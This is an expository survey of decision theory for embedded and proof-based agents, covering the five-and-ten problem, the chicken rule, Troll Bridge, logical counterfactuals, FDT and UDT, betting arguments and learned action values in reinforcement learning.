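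### Adding uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can make the usual mistake even when it is unsure that it is in a five-and-ten problem. If it is 95% certain, it can make the mistake within that 95%. Suppose the bills also pay their face value in the other 5% of cases, but the agent has no spurious proof about those cases. It then values the $10 bill at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = $0.50 and the $5 bill at $5, so it takes the $5.

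Uncertainty about its own hardware isn't a reliable remedy either, as the cosmic-ray example showed.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that goes along with any proof about its own behaviour, so it takes the $5 if someone proves that it will. This is provable in Peano arithmetic from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that the agent takes the $5. An adversary could show the agent this proof, or the agent could find it on its own. To avoid this, the agent must be willing to defy a proof that it will take a given action.

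The *chicken rule* builds this defiance into the program. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose we add this rule to the five-and-ten agent and have it check the $10 first. If S had a proof, PA would prove both that taking the $10 pays $10 and that it pays $0. PA would therefore prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. But on finding that proof, the agent would take the $10. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, because a proof of S no longer leads the agent to take the $5. If PA is consistent, S has no proof, and the agent takes the $10.

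Some proof-based agents follow this rule implicitly. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Slepnev's agent starts from the best result and works down, looking first for a proof that one-boxing gets it both the million and the thousand, then for a proof that two-boxing does, then for a proof that one-boxing gets it the million, and so on. It finds the third proof and one-boxes. If it could prove that it would one-box, then "if I two-box, I get both prizes" would also be provable, because its first half would be provably false. The agent would find that proof at the second step and take both boxes. So if PA proves only true sentences, it can't prove that this agent one-boxes, even though the agent does.

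The chicken rule protects only the agent that follows it. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to select it, so its brain scans can show that it will select 5. For an onlooker who has the scans, "if it had taken the $10, it would have got nothing" is true as a matter of logic, just as it was for the agent. The onlooker needs another way to work out what taking the $10 would have led to, and the rule doesn't provide one.

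The rule also commits the agent to an action whose value it hasn't checked. If its logic were inconsistent, the agent would prove that it won't do some terrible thing, and would then do it. The Troll Bridge problem exploits this weakness.

### Replacing the agent with a fixed copy

In the forum post *A Rephrasing Of and Footnote To An Embedded Agency Proposal*, JoshuaOSHickman suggests that the agent make a copy of itself that always returns 10 in this decision, then prove what the universe pays when it runs that copy, rather than ask what follows from "A() = 10". The agent does the same with a copy that always returns 5. It is easy to prove that a universe running the first copy pays $10, and the proof doesn't depend on what the original agent does.

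His example is a professor who wonders what would happen if he slashed his own tyres. The professor is sensible, so if he did this, he would presumably have an excellent reason, such as having driven into a river and needing the air in the tyres to breathe. But that is no reason to slash them now. He should ask what would happen if someone just like him simply did it, whatever the reason.

The proposal solves the five-and-ten problem, but one commenter objected that it is essentially a causal intervention and might not solve the other problems that motivated proof-based agents. It also needs a universe program with a slot for different agents. Demski and Garrabrant argue that separating the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole in it is already most of the work. An embedded agent would have to find this separation for itself.

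Hickman's post describes a further difficulty that arises when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates only if its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. A fixed copy does the same thing whatever its opponent does, so the program defects against both copies, and the agent concludes that it should defect too. Hickman addresses this by adding the assumption that agents who read each other's code should not distinguish between a choice fixed in advance and one made on the spot.

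### The Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes agents that avoid spurious proofs by a version of the chicken rule but still reach a strange conclusion. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, which in the first version means that the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

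| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Like Slepnev's agent, this one takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It starts by looking for a proof that crossing pays 10, and it stays if it finds nothing useful. It therefore crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

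1. Suppose that B has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Given its program, it must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
4. Either of these, together with the proof of B, implies that the agent doesn't cross, because it can't get two different payoffs. So PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the first half is false. The agent crosses when it finds such a proof, and PA can verify that it does. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, which makes PA inconsistent.
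6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is B. So if B has a proof, B is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent finds the proof of B. It can also prove that staying pays 0, so unless PA really is inconsistent, it stays.

Demski's original version applied Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses, and a commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the problem because the theorem is applied only after both suppositions have been dropped.

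Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, not to its decision to stay. A consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. But it ought to be unsure, and if PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the troll has nothing to punish.

### Agents that use conditional probabilities

We might expect an agent that can weigh risks to do better. If it thought the bridge would blow up with probability p, crossing would be worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, so it should cross whenever p is below one half.

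Demski gives the agent probabilities that respect logic, so that anything it can refute has probability zero. Its version of the chicken rule is to cross if P(cross) = 0 and to stay if P(stay) = 0. Otherwise it follows evidential decision theory (EDT), taking the action with the higher expected utility and staying if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. Let B again be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument is shorter this time:

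1. Suppose that B has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. Since B has a proof, the agent gives no probability to crossing and getting anything other than −10. If P(cross) is above zero, the expected utility of crossing is −10. This is worse than staying, so the agent would not have crossed for the sake of expected utility.
3. It must therefore have crossed because P(cross) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
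4. So if B has a proof, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof.

The agent assigns P(−10 | cross) = 1, so it stays. If the explosion had a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, crossing would be worth the risk unless the agent was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. But the argument would still make the agent certain of it, so the agent would stay, and its decision would be wrong as well as its reasoning.

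Demski compares this to the smoking case. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of a fault in its reasoning, and this fault plays the part of the harmful gene. He thinks the cases are alike because proof-based agents, like EDT, evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. He has defended EDT against similar criticisms elsewhere, but says those defences do not work for the Troll Bridge.

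Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts it as a dumb reason. The agent can then argue that if crossing is provably bad, it would cross only while exploring or because P(cross) = 0, and the troll punishes both. By Löb's theorem, crossing is provably bad. Demski reports, without giving a proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof that crossing is bad and stop.

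An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, isn't vulnerable in the same way. The troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent explores, which makes it harder for the agent to learn to cross. But if the agent starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, it crosses every time.

Proof-based agents thus need some form of the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but all of Demski's examples depend on a version of that rule. He doesn't recommend dropping it, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. He thinks a full account of logical counterfactuals might replace it.

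### Does crossing show that the agent is unsound?

The disputed step is the inference from "I cross" to "my logic is inconsistent". One commenter paraphrased the agent as reasoning that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. This reasoning sounds sensible, since someone who had read the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

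Another commenter replied that this is the right way for an observer to reason about the agent, but the wrong way for the agent to decide what to do. PA's consistency affects what the agent does, not the other way round. An agent that stays to avoid being inconsistent is acting as if it could choose whether PA is consistent. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory accept this consequence and therefore think the problem is unfair. Demski agrees that his criticism of proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether this kind of control is unreasonable.

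He illustrates the mistake with a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. She concludes that she would bungle the checkmate if she endangered her queen, so she doesn't make the move. In the discussion, Demski concedes that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence that a player's next moves will be foolish too. But the reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to follow it with foolish moves.

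By this test, the purely logical agent has a reasonable defence. It never takes risks without a proof, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe, so it has an independent reason to think that something would be wrong if it crossed. The probabilistic agent lacks this defence, because it is allowed to take risks and had no reason to consider crossing foolish before it found the proof. The probabilistic version is therefore the stronger objection, and it applies to conditional probabilities as well as proofs.

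The result also depends on details of the program. Demski discusses the objection that the original argument fails if the agent crosses by default instead of staying. He answers that the troll can also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. In general, he designs the troll to punish crossing for whatever the supporters of a given decision theory would themselves consider a bad reason to cross. The agent can then no longer be accused of trying to control PA, but it still rejects crossing because of a circular argument about its own foolishness.

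### Agents that are not logically perfect

Demski argues that the problem also affects real agents, which can't find every proof. The agent only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. Until then it may think that crossing is probably safe, but afterward it is certain that crossing leads to the explosion.

A commenter objected that this makes "has a proof" ambiguous. If it means "has a proof in PA", step 2 of the probabilistic argument fails, because the agent may not have found the proof and may cross for ordinary reasons. If it means "has a proof that the agent finds", the argument is about a system that proves only finitely many things, and the standard form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski accepts the second reading and cites Critch's bounded version of the theorem. He admits that this needs extra assumptions and that a limited search isn't guaranteed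 to find the right proof. His reply therefore shows only that imperfect agents can fail at the bridge, not that all of them will.

Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reaches the troublesome proof. Demski points out that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other estimates are still unreliable. It would also need a way to recognise harmful lines of thought without following them, and nobody has shown how to do this in general.

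### Are the cases too artificial?

Demski uses the Troll Bridge to test theories of counterfactuals, because it is hard to work out what a theory implies in a complicated real situation. He says that real cases like the troll that checks the consistency of arithmetic are not high on his list of concerns, and that the most relevant one he can think of would involve alien superintelligences trolling an AI built by humans.

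Demski and Garrabrant say much the same about the five-and-ten problem. They think it exposes a gap in our understanding of what it means for an action to have consequences, since the confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will malfunction when they infer their own actions.

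People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who is sure she will take it may have absurd ideas about the alternative, for example that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because she still thinks taking the $5 would be worse. The formal agent instead knows that it will take the $5, and its absurd belief about the $10 keeps it from discovering its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a person could end up in the agent's position, and they conclude that human decision-making does something we don't yet understand.

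## Reasoning about actions that are logically impossible

If a deterministic program returns 5, then "the program returns 10" contradicts the program's code together with the axioms of arithmetic. Filling in P_A for the $10 bill still requires specifying what would follow if the program returned 10. A supposition like this, which contradicts logical or mathematical fact, is called a logical counterfactual. The five-and-ten agent goes wrong because it handles such suppositions with ordinary logic, in which anything follows from them.

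### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

On David Lewis's account, a counterfactual is false only if its consequent fails in some nearest world where its antecedent is true. An impossible antecedent is true in no possible world, so every counterfactual that has one is true. This view is called vacuism, and Timothy Williamson defends it because it keeps the logic of counterfactuals strong.

*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false, but under vacuism both are true.

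Vacuism also makes the expected utility calculation go wrong. Suppose an agent takes the $10 bill and knows that it does, so that taking the $5 bill is impossible. Gibbard and Harper's formula weights each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual. Under vacuism, "If I took the $5, I would get $0" is true, and so are the versions with $5 and $10. Each outcome therefore has a weight of 1, and taking the $5 bill is worth $0 + $5 + $10 = $15. By this calculation, the agent should take the $5 bill.

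The rival view adds impossible worlds, where contradictions can be true. Daniel Nolan, who introduced them into this debate, required every possible world to be more similar to ours than any impossible one. Impossible worlds therefore affect a counterfactual's truth only when its antecedent is impossible.

Huang and Wen object to treating all impossibilities alike. Gold essentially has atomic number 79, so it is metaphysically impossible for it to have atomic number 50. But someone who supposes that it does can still use ordinary logic to conclude that it would be a metal. Their system, SCP, therefore has three layers of worlds. The innermost layer contains the metaphysically possible worlds. The next contains worlds that violate metaphysical necessities but obey classical logic, and the outermost contains "anti-logical" worlds, where classical logic can fail.

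For each antecedent, a selection function picks a set of worlds, and the conditional is true if its consequent holds in all of them. If the antecedent is true in some world that obeys classical logic, the function can pick only worlds of that kind. In anti-logical worlds, the model assigns a truth value to each sentence separately, so P can be true while "P or Q" is false. SCP still allows the function to pick no worlds, which makes the conditional true by default. An extended system, SCP1, rules this out.

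We could place "the program returns 10" in the middle layer by giving up a line of the code or a fact of arithmetic, but we would have to choose which. If we keep all the code and all the arithmetic, only anti-logical worlds are left, where "the agent gets $10" and "the agent gets $0" can both be true. An SCP model contains no probabilities, and if we added them, the weights on the two payoffs could sum to more than one. Impossible worlds allow a sensible P_A, but the logic doesn't determine it.

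### Changing the output of the decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes that the function returns that action everywhere it is computed. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same idea as part of updateless decision theory, and credit it to Yudkowsky and, independently, Wolfgang Spohn.

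In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary causal intervention changes one program's action and leaves the other's alone. FDT adds a variable to the model for the output of the function that both programs compute, with an arrow to each program's action. Setting this variable to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, for a payoff of 2. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same answer here. But in Evidential Blackmail, an EDT agent pays, while an FDT agent refuses because the output of its decision function doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

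The other player needn't be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. If the model includes a random variable for this, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

These calculations are easy because someone has already drawn the right arrows. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for drawing them. An agent with a detailed physical model of the world would have to recognise its own function in a pattern of molecules, or in a deliberately obscured program in another language. It would also have to decide what happens to algorithms that merely correlate with its own, such as those of people who roughly know how it behaves.

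Logic doesn't provide the missing rule. If the function in fact returns "defect", then "the function returns cooperate" implies every mathematical statement, true or false. Changing everything it implies would leave no arithmetic for calculating the payoffs, while changing only one program's action would take us back to causal decision theory (CDT). FDT has to change the twin's move but keep arithmetic fixed, so it needs a principle for deciding what changes and what stays the same.

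Soares and Fallenstein also consider leaving this work to formal proofs, as Slepnev's agent does. The agent then doesn't have to find its copies, because any proof of what its choice leads to must already account for them. But suppose a program always returns "low", though "high", "medium" and "low" pay 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the program doesn't return "medium", so it also proves that if the program returned "medium", it would get 3. If a proof search finds this implication first, it picks "medium" as the program's best option. As we saw earlier, an agent that evaluates its own choices this way avoids the error by acting against any such proof, but that doesn't tell us what would have been best for the simpler program.

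A proof-based agent can do poorly even when its proofs are sound. In a game that Slepnev devised, a person and a proof-based agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so its greater predictive ability leaves it with the smaller share.

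### Suppositions that are hard to refute

Some contradictions take a long time to find, so another approach is to treat a supposition as coherent until we reach a proof that refutes it, and to accept whatever follows from it by proofs shorter than that one.

In the five-and-ten problem, for example, suppose it takes 3 lines to prove that taking the $10 bill pays $10, and at least 1,000 lines to prove that the agent doesn't take it. If we stop at 100 lines, we find the correct payoff and no contradiction. We also avoid the spurious proof that taking the $10 bill pays nothing. Together with the 3-line proof, that proof would show that the agent doesn't take the bill, so it can't be much shorter than 1,000 lines.

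This approach, like the agent that acts on the first short proof, fails when a long calculation precedes the payment. If it takes 5,000 lines to prove that taking the $10 bill pays $10, then after 100 lines we know nothing about the payoff, and by 5,000 lines we may have found the contradiction.

Proof lengths also depend on the choice of axioms. Adding "the agent returns 5" as an axiom doesn't change which theorems we can prove, since it was already a theorem. But we can now refute "the agent returns 10" in a line or two, so the supposition leads to a contradiction too quickly to be useful. An agent that stored its past conclusions as axioms would lose its counterfactuals in this way. An expected utility maximiser would also still need some way to convert proof lengths into probabilities.

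### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

The logical inductors mentioned earlier come from the theory of logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor can assign a probability of 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is 7 until it has had time to calculate the digit.

Such a system can't satisfy the usual standard of coherence, under which a reasoner is irrational if a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it would accept but that together guarantee it a loss (a Dutch book). Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that this test is fair only if the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the reasoner. It's unclear what that means when the two know the same axioms but have worked out different consequences. Logical induction instead requires that the reasoner not be *easy* to exploit. Roughly, no betting strategy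 that is simple and quick enough to compute should be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

An inductor could supply P_A until the agent works out its own choice. Suppose the warehouse robot hasn't finished running its program. Its inductor assigns probability 0.3 to "the program returns the ramp" and 0.18 to "the program returns the ramp and the cart arrives", so the probability of success given the ramp is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. The robot didn't need an impossible world to calculate this, because it doesn't yet know whether taking the ramp is impossible.

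Once the robot proves that it will take the lift, the ratio becomes 0/0 again. Before then, the estimates may be poor. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and later experience corrects only the beliefs it bears on.

Demski's January 2019 post *CDT=EDT=UDT* gives an example in which experience doesn't help. An agent repeatedly plays a version of Newcomb's problem with two glass boxes, a small one with $100 and a large one that may contain $1,000. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent facing two full boxes, then fills the large box for the real agent only if the simulated agent takes only that box.

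The real agent therefore sees a full large box only on rounds when it then leaves the small one. It never observes what happens if it sees two full boxes and takes both, so traders in the inductor's market never lose bets about that outcome. If a rich trader bets that it would be a disaster, the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000. If a rich trader bets that it would be wonderful, the agent is disposed to take both boxes, and it usually finds the large one empty.

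Demski points out that the agent has relevant data. It can run its own program on the input "two full boxes" to find out what it would do, and it can observe that the large box is empty whenever the program outputs "take both". When he wrote the post, he hadn't found a learning algorithm that used this information.

### Counterfactuals as subjective expectations

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that it may be a mistake to look for the one correct logical counterfactual. He compares this to probability theory, whose axioms require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to one but don't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, an agent might be free to hold many different expectations about the actions it doesn't take, as long as they satisfy certain coherence rules. He credits this approach to Sam Eisenstat.

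The basic rule of the most permissive version is that if the agent believes A would lead to B, and then does A, B must happen. The agent takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation. It doesn't use the chicken rule or explore at random, although it may run experiments when the value of the information outweighs the downsides of getting it. It can therefore avoid pressing a button that it thinks might destroy the world, whereas an agent that explores at random would eventually press it.

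Demski thinks this is too permissive, partly because of how such an agent learns. Suppose it repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box, a possible $10 in the big one, and a perfect predictor. It is about to act and gives each option a probability of one half. It is considering two hypotheses about its payoffs:

| Hypothesis | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| My choice makes no difference to the big box | 5 | 6 |
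| The prediction always matches my choice | 10 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes and gets $10, as the second hypothesis predicted. If the agent still mainly believes the first hypothesis despite this result, it concludes that the box was full and that two-boxing would have paid $11. A trader who bet that two-boxing would pay $1 therefore probably loses money, even though the agent never tested what two-boxing would pay.

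With ordinary conditional bets, the market would refund all bets on two-boxing after the agent one-boxed. The second hypothesis would then profit from its correct predictions. Demski would like the agent to learn in this way, but he leaves open whether doing so would cause trouble elsewhere.

### The betting argument

Demski's main objection to the permissive view is a Dutch book argument. He argues that a bookmaker can make an agent lose money for certain if the agent gives an action a positive probability and its counterfactual expectation for that action differs from its conditional expectation. The argument applies to any kind of counterfactual, including causal and logical ones.

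We can illustrate it with the earlier Newcomb case, in which the agent is equally likely to take one box or two and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Her conditional expectation for two-boxing is $11,000, and her causal expectation is $501,000. The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. Before she chooses, he offers her a bet for $200 that applies only if she two-boxes. It pays her $500 if the opaque box is empty and costs her $500 if it is full.
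2. She evaluates the bet with her ordinary probabilities, as she would any other bet. It is worth 0.495 × 500 − 0.005 × 500 = $245, so she buys it.
3. As she chooses between the boxes, he offers to buy the bet back for $100.
4. She now uses her causal probabilities. If she two-boxes, the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, so the bet is worth nothing. If she one-boxes, the bet doesn't apply. She sells it in either case.
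5. She has lost $100, whatever she chose and whatever was in the box.

She would have had no reason to sell at a loss if her causal and conditional expectations for two-boxing had been equal. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything she doesn't.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a related argument. In one scenario, a causal decision theorist makes a single choice that loses money on average. The paper extends this to a sequence of choices in which the loss is certain.

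A causal decision theorist could reply that the agent should foresee that she will accept the second offer and sell, and so decline the first bet, just as an agent with circular preferences can sometimes avoid a money pump by looking ahead. But she would then turn down a bet that costs $200 and that she values at $245, only because she expects to sell it later for too little, and she would pay for a guarantee that the second offer won't come.

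The argument also requires her to be unsure what she will do. If she is certain that she will two-box, her conditional and causal expectations for two-boxing are the same. They can still differ for one-boxing, but a bet that applies only if she one-boxes is worthless to her. Demski accepts that the argument doesn't cover actions the agent knows it won't take, so it doesn't settle what an agent that has proved it will take the $5 should expect from the $10. He replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of their choices, and that a decision theory should also work well for agents who are unsure.

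The source of her uncertainty matters. Suppose she is unsure only because her hand occasionally moves at random. She isn't choosing on those occasions, so she sells the bet only when she acts deliberately, and the loss is no longer certain.

### How the agent could cross the bridge

If counterfactual expectations have to equal conditional ones, it seems simplest to use the conditional ones and follow EDT. But EDT refuses to cross the Troll Bridge. Demski answers that the two expectations should agree in reality, but the agent shouldn't *calculate* one from the other, so they can differ within a hypothetical argument.

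The argument against crossing starts by assuming there is a proof that crossing yields a utility of −10. Given such a proof, an EDT agent would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes crossing for that reason.

Suppose the agent has a separate counterfactual expectation of +10 for crossing, which the proof doesn't force it to change. The agent can then cross because crossing looks good. That isn't a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. The supposed proof no longer implies that crossing is bad, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation of crossing can also be +10. The two expectations then agree, so a bookmaker can't exploit the agent.

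Demski considers a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. In his view, this troll would punish everyone who reasons differently from EDT, and an EDT agent wouldn't cross anyway. Nobody could cross safely, so we could no longer say that the agent ought to have crossed.

He hasn't constructed such an agent. Its rules would have to be strong enough to make its counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as it learns, but weak enough that a proof about crossing doesn't immediately change the counterfactual expectation. One option is a new kind of conditional bet, which the market refunds if the condition is false, but whose price can stay the same after a proof that the condition implies some outcome. This departs further from standard probability than Popper's and Rényi's theories, in which a proof that A implies C still makes P(C | A) equal to one whenever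 P(A) is positive.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Some problems remain even if the agent knows exactly what each action leads to. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can plant a computer virus that would cost both him and an AI system at least $150 million. The system can prevent the damage by paying him $100 million. He can predict the system perfectly and plants the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a system that follows CDT pays. But he would never have planted the virus if it were a system that refuses.

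Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to deal with such cases. The agent considers *policies*, which specify an action for every observation it might make. It evaluates them using the probabilities it had before making any observations, then follows the best one. In the virus case, the agent loses nothing by adopting the policy of refusing, so it refuses even if it sees a virus.

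Demski and colleagues illustrate UDT with counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, paying loses $10, so agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse, but an agent that follows UDT pays.

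Demski came to doubt that conditional expectations were the whole answer, largely because some problems, such as the one with two glass boxes, force an agent to give some action a probability of zero. He then reconsidered his betting argument, which criticises CDT for valuing the same thing differently at different times. EDT is also inconsistent over time. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an EDT agent wants to be one that pays before the coin is tossed, but refuses to pay afterwards. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he wrote that his reasons for making CDT agree with EDT seemed to support UDT more directly.

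He later added a note that he no longer endorsed that post's direction. When he revised the betting argument in October 2020, he distinguished problems where only the actions taken affect the payoffs from those where the agent's policy also matters. In Newcomb's problem, only the action taken matters, and EDT is consistent over time. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent would do after heads affects what it gets after tails. So the betting argument can support a constraint on counterfactuals without settling whether the agent should choose policies.

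Choosing policies doesn't remove the need for logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant in which the researcher has a copy of the system's original code, and the system can rewrite itself before he decides whether to plant the virus. A system that chooses policies but evaluates them causally reasons that rewriting itself won't affect what he predicts from the old code. If he predicts a refusal, he won't plant the virus whether or not the system commits to refusing. If he predicts payment, he will plant it, and the commitment would cost the system an extra $50 million. The system therefore doesn't commit, and he can predict this. To see the benefit of committing, the system has to recognise that it is still running the original program, which will reach the same decision in his prediction.

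There are two versions of UDT, and the problem is visible in both formulas. In UDT 1.0, the agent that observes o chooses the action a that maximises

E(U | on observing o, I do a).

In UDT 1.1, it chooses the policy π that maximises

E(U | my policy is π).

Both expectations use the agent's original probabilities. But a deterministic program has only one policy, so every other policy contradicts its code, just as an unchosen action does. With two possible observations and two actions for each, three of the four policies are impossible. Demski and colleagues treat "I do a" as a sentence in the agent's own language, which isn't a contradiction for an agent that doesn't yet know its policy in detail. Logical induction relies on the same kind of ignorance.

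UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. It knows which round it is in, so UDT 1.0 treats the two choices separately. If the agent thinks its other choice will be green with probability g, pressing green is worth $10g and pressing red $5(1 − g), so it presses red if g is below one third. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and picks green both times.

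### Agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves

An agent's decision theory can give it a reason to replace that theory. For example, a CDT agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself has reason to modify itself to cooperate before it is copied. Demski and colleagues ask when a UDT agent would have no reason to replace its decision theory. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

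One assumption in the analysis of UDT 1.1 is that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. A policy that rewrites the agent then has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behaviour without rewriting it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

The proof is short because a UDT 1.1 agent makes all of its choices at once. A realistic agent has to work out some of its choices when it gets to them, so it needs a reason to trust choices that it can't yet predict. The main theorem for UDT 1.0 addresses this need. It shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knows it will follow UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, even if it doesn't know which actions it will take.

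Some of these assumptions are strong. A modification can change only one choice and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must expect its choices to fit together, which rules out cases like the coloured buttons. It must also expect "whatever action turns out to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best particular action it could name. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

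The theorems also take the conditional expectations in the UDT formulas as given. They show that an agent with suitable expectations can trust itself, but don't explain where it should get expectations about policies it won't follow. Logical induction is the natural candidate, but an updateless agent keeps using its original probabilities, and a logical inductor's initial probabilities are nearly arbitrary, so the agent would be committing to plans it made before doing any thinking.

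Demski and colleagues suggest that a good updateless agent should act as if it had learned from its calculations unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair.

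Applying this to mathematical reasoning is harder because it isn't clear what counts as an observation. Demski and colleagues propose using the inductor's entire belief state as the observation. But at any time the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of these probabilities would be much longer than any of those sentences. The inductor therefore has no probability for its own current state, and UDT would need one. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules that extend the inductor's probabilities to these longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further rules, this would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0 to an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows.

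## Expected utility in actual AI systems

Programmers rarely write an action-outcome model by hand, and most current AI systems learn from data instead. Some learn a single number for each action, some learn to predict what follows an action, and some learn to predict whole sequences that include their own actions. The design determines whether and where the system represents P_A, and which actions it evaluates badly.

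### Learned action values

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Many methods estimate an action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and then continuing in some specified way. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A common method called Q-learning updates the estimate after every step:

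new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received and α sets how fast the estimate changes.

Q(s, a) serves as the expected utility, but it combines the probabilities and utilities into one number. A value of 0.6 for the ramp could mean a reward of 1 on 60% of trips or a reward of 0.6 on every trip, and the system can't distinguish the two. If its designers change the rewards, the system has to learn the values again.

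The system has no sound estimate for actions it hasn't tried. In the second warehouse, for example, the ramp is the better choice. Suppose both values start at 0, α is 0.1, a trip ends the task, and the robot always takes the action with the higher value. If its first success is with the lift, the lift's value rises to 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. That value later settles around 0.725, the lift's success rate, and never returns to 0, so the robot never tries the ramp, whose value stays at the 0 the designer chose. Exploration can fix this, within the limits described earlier.

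Larger systems use a neural network, which estimates the value of untried actions from their resemblance to tried ones. A system that learns from a fixed log can't test these estimates, and choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select the one it has overestimated most. Suppose each of ten untried routes would succeed half the time, and the network independently rates each one at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The chance that it rates at least one of them at 0.9 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The robot then prefers that route to a lift that succeeds 82.5% of the time.

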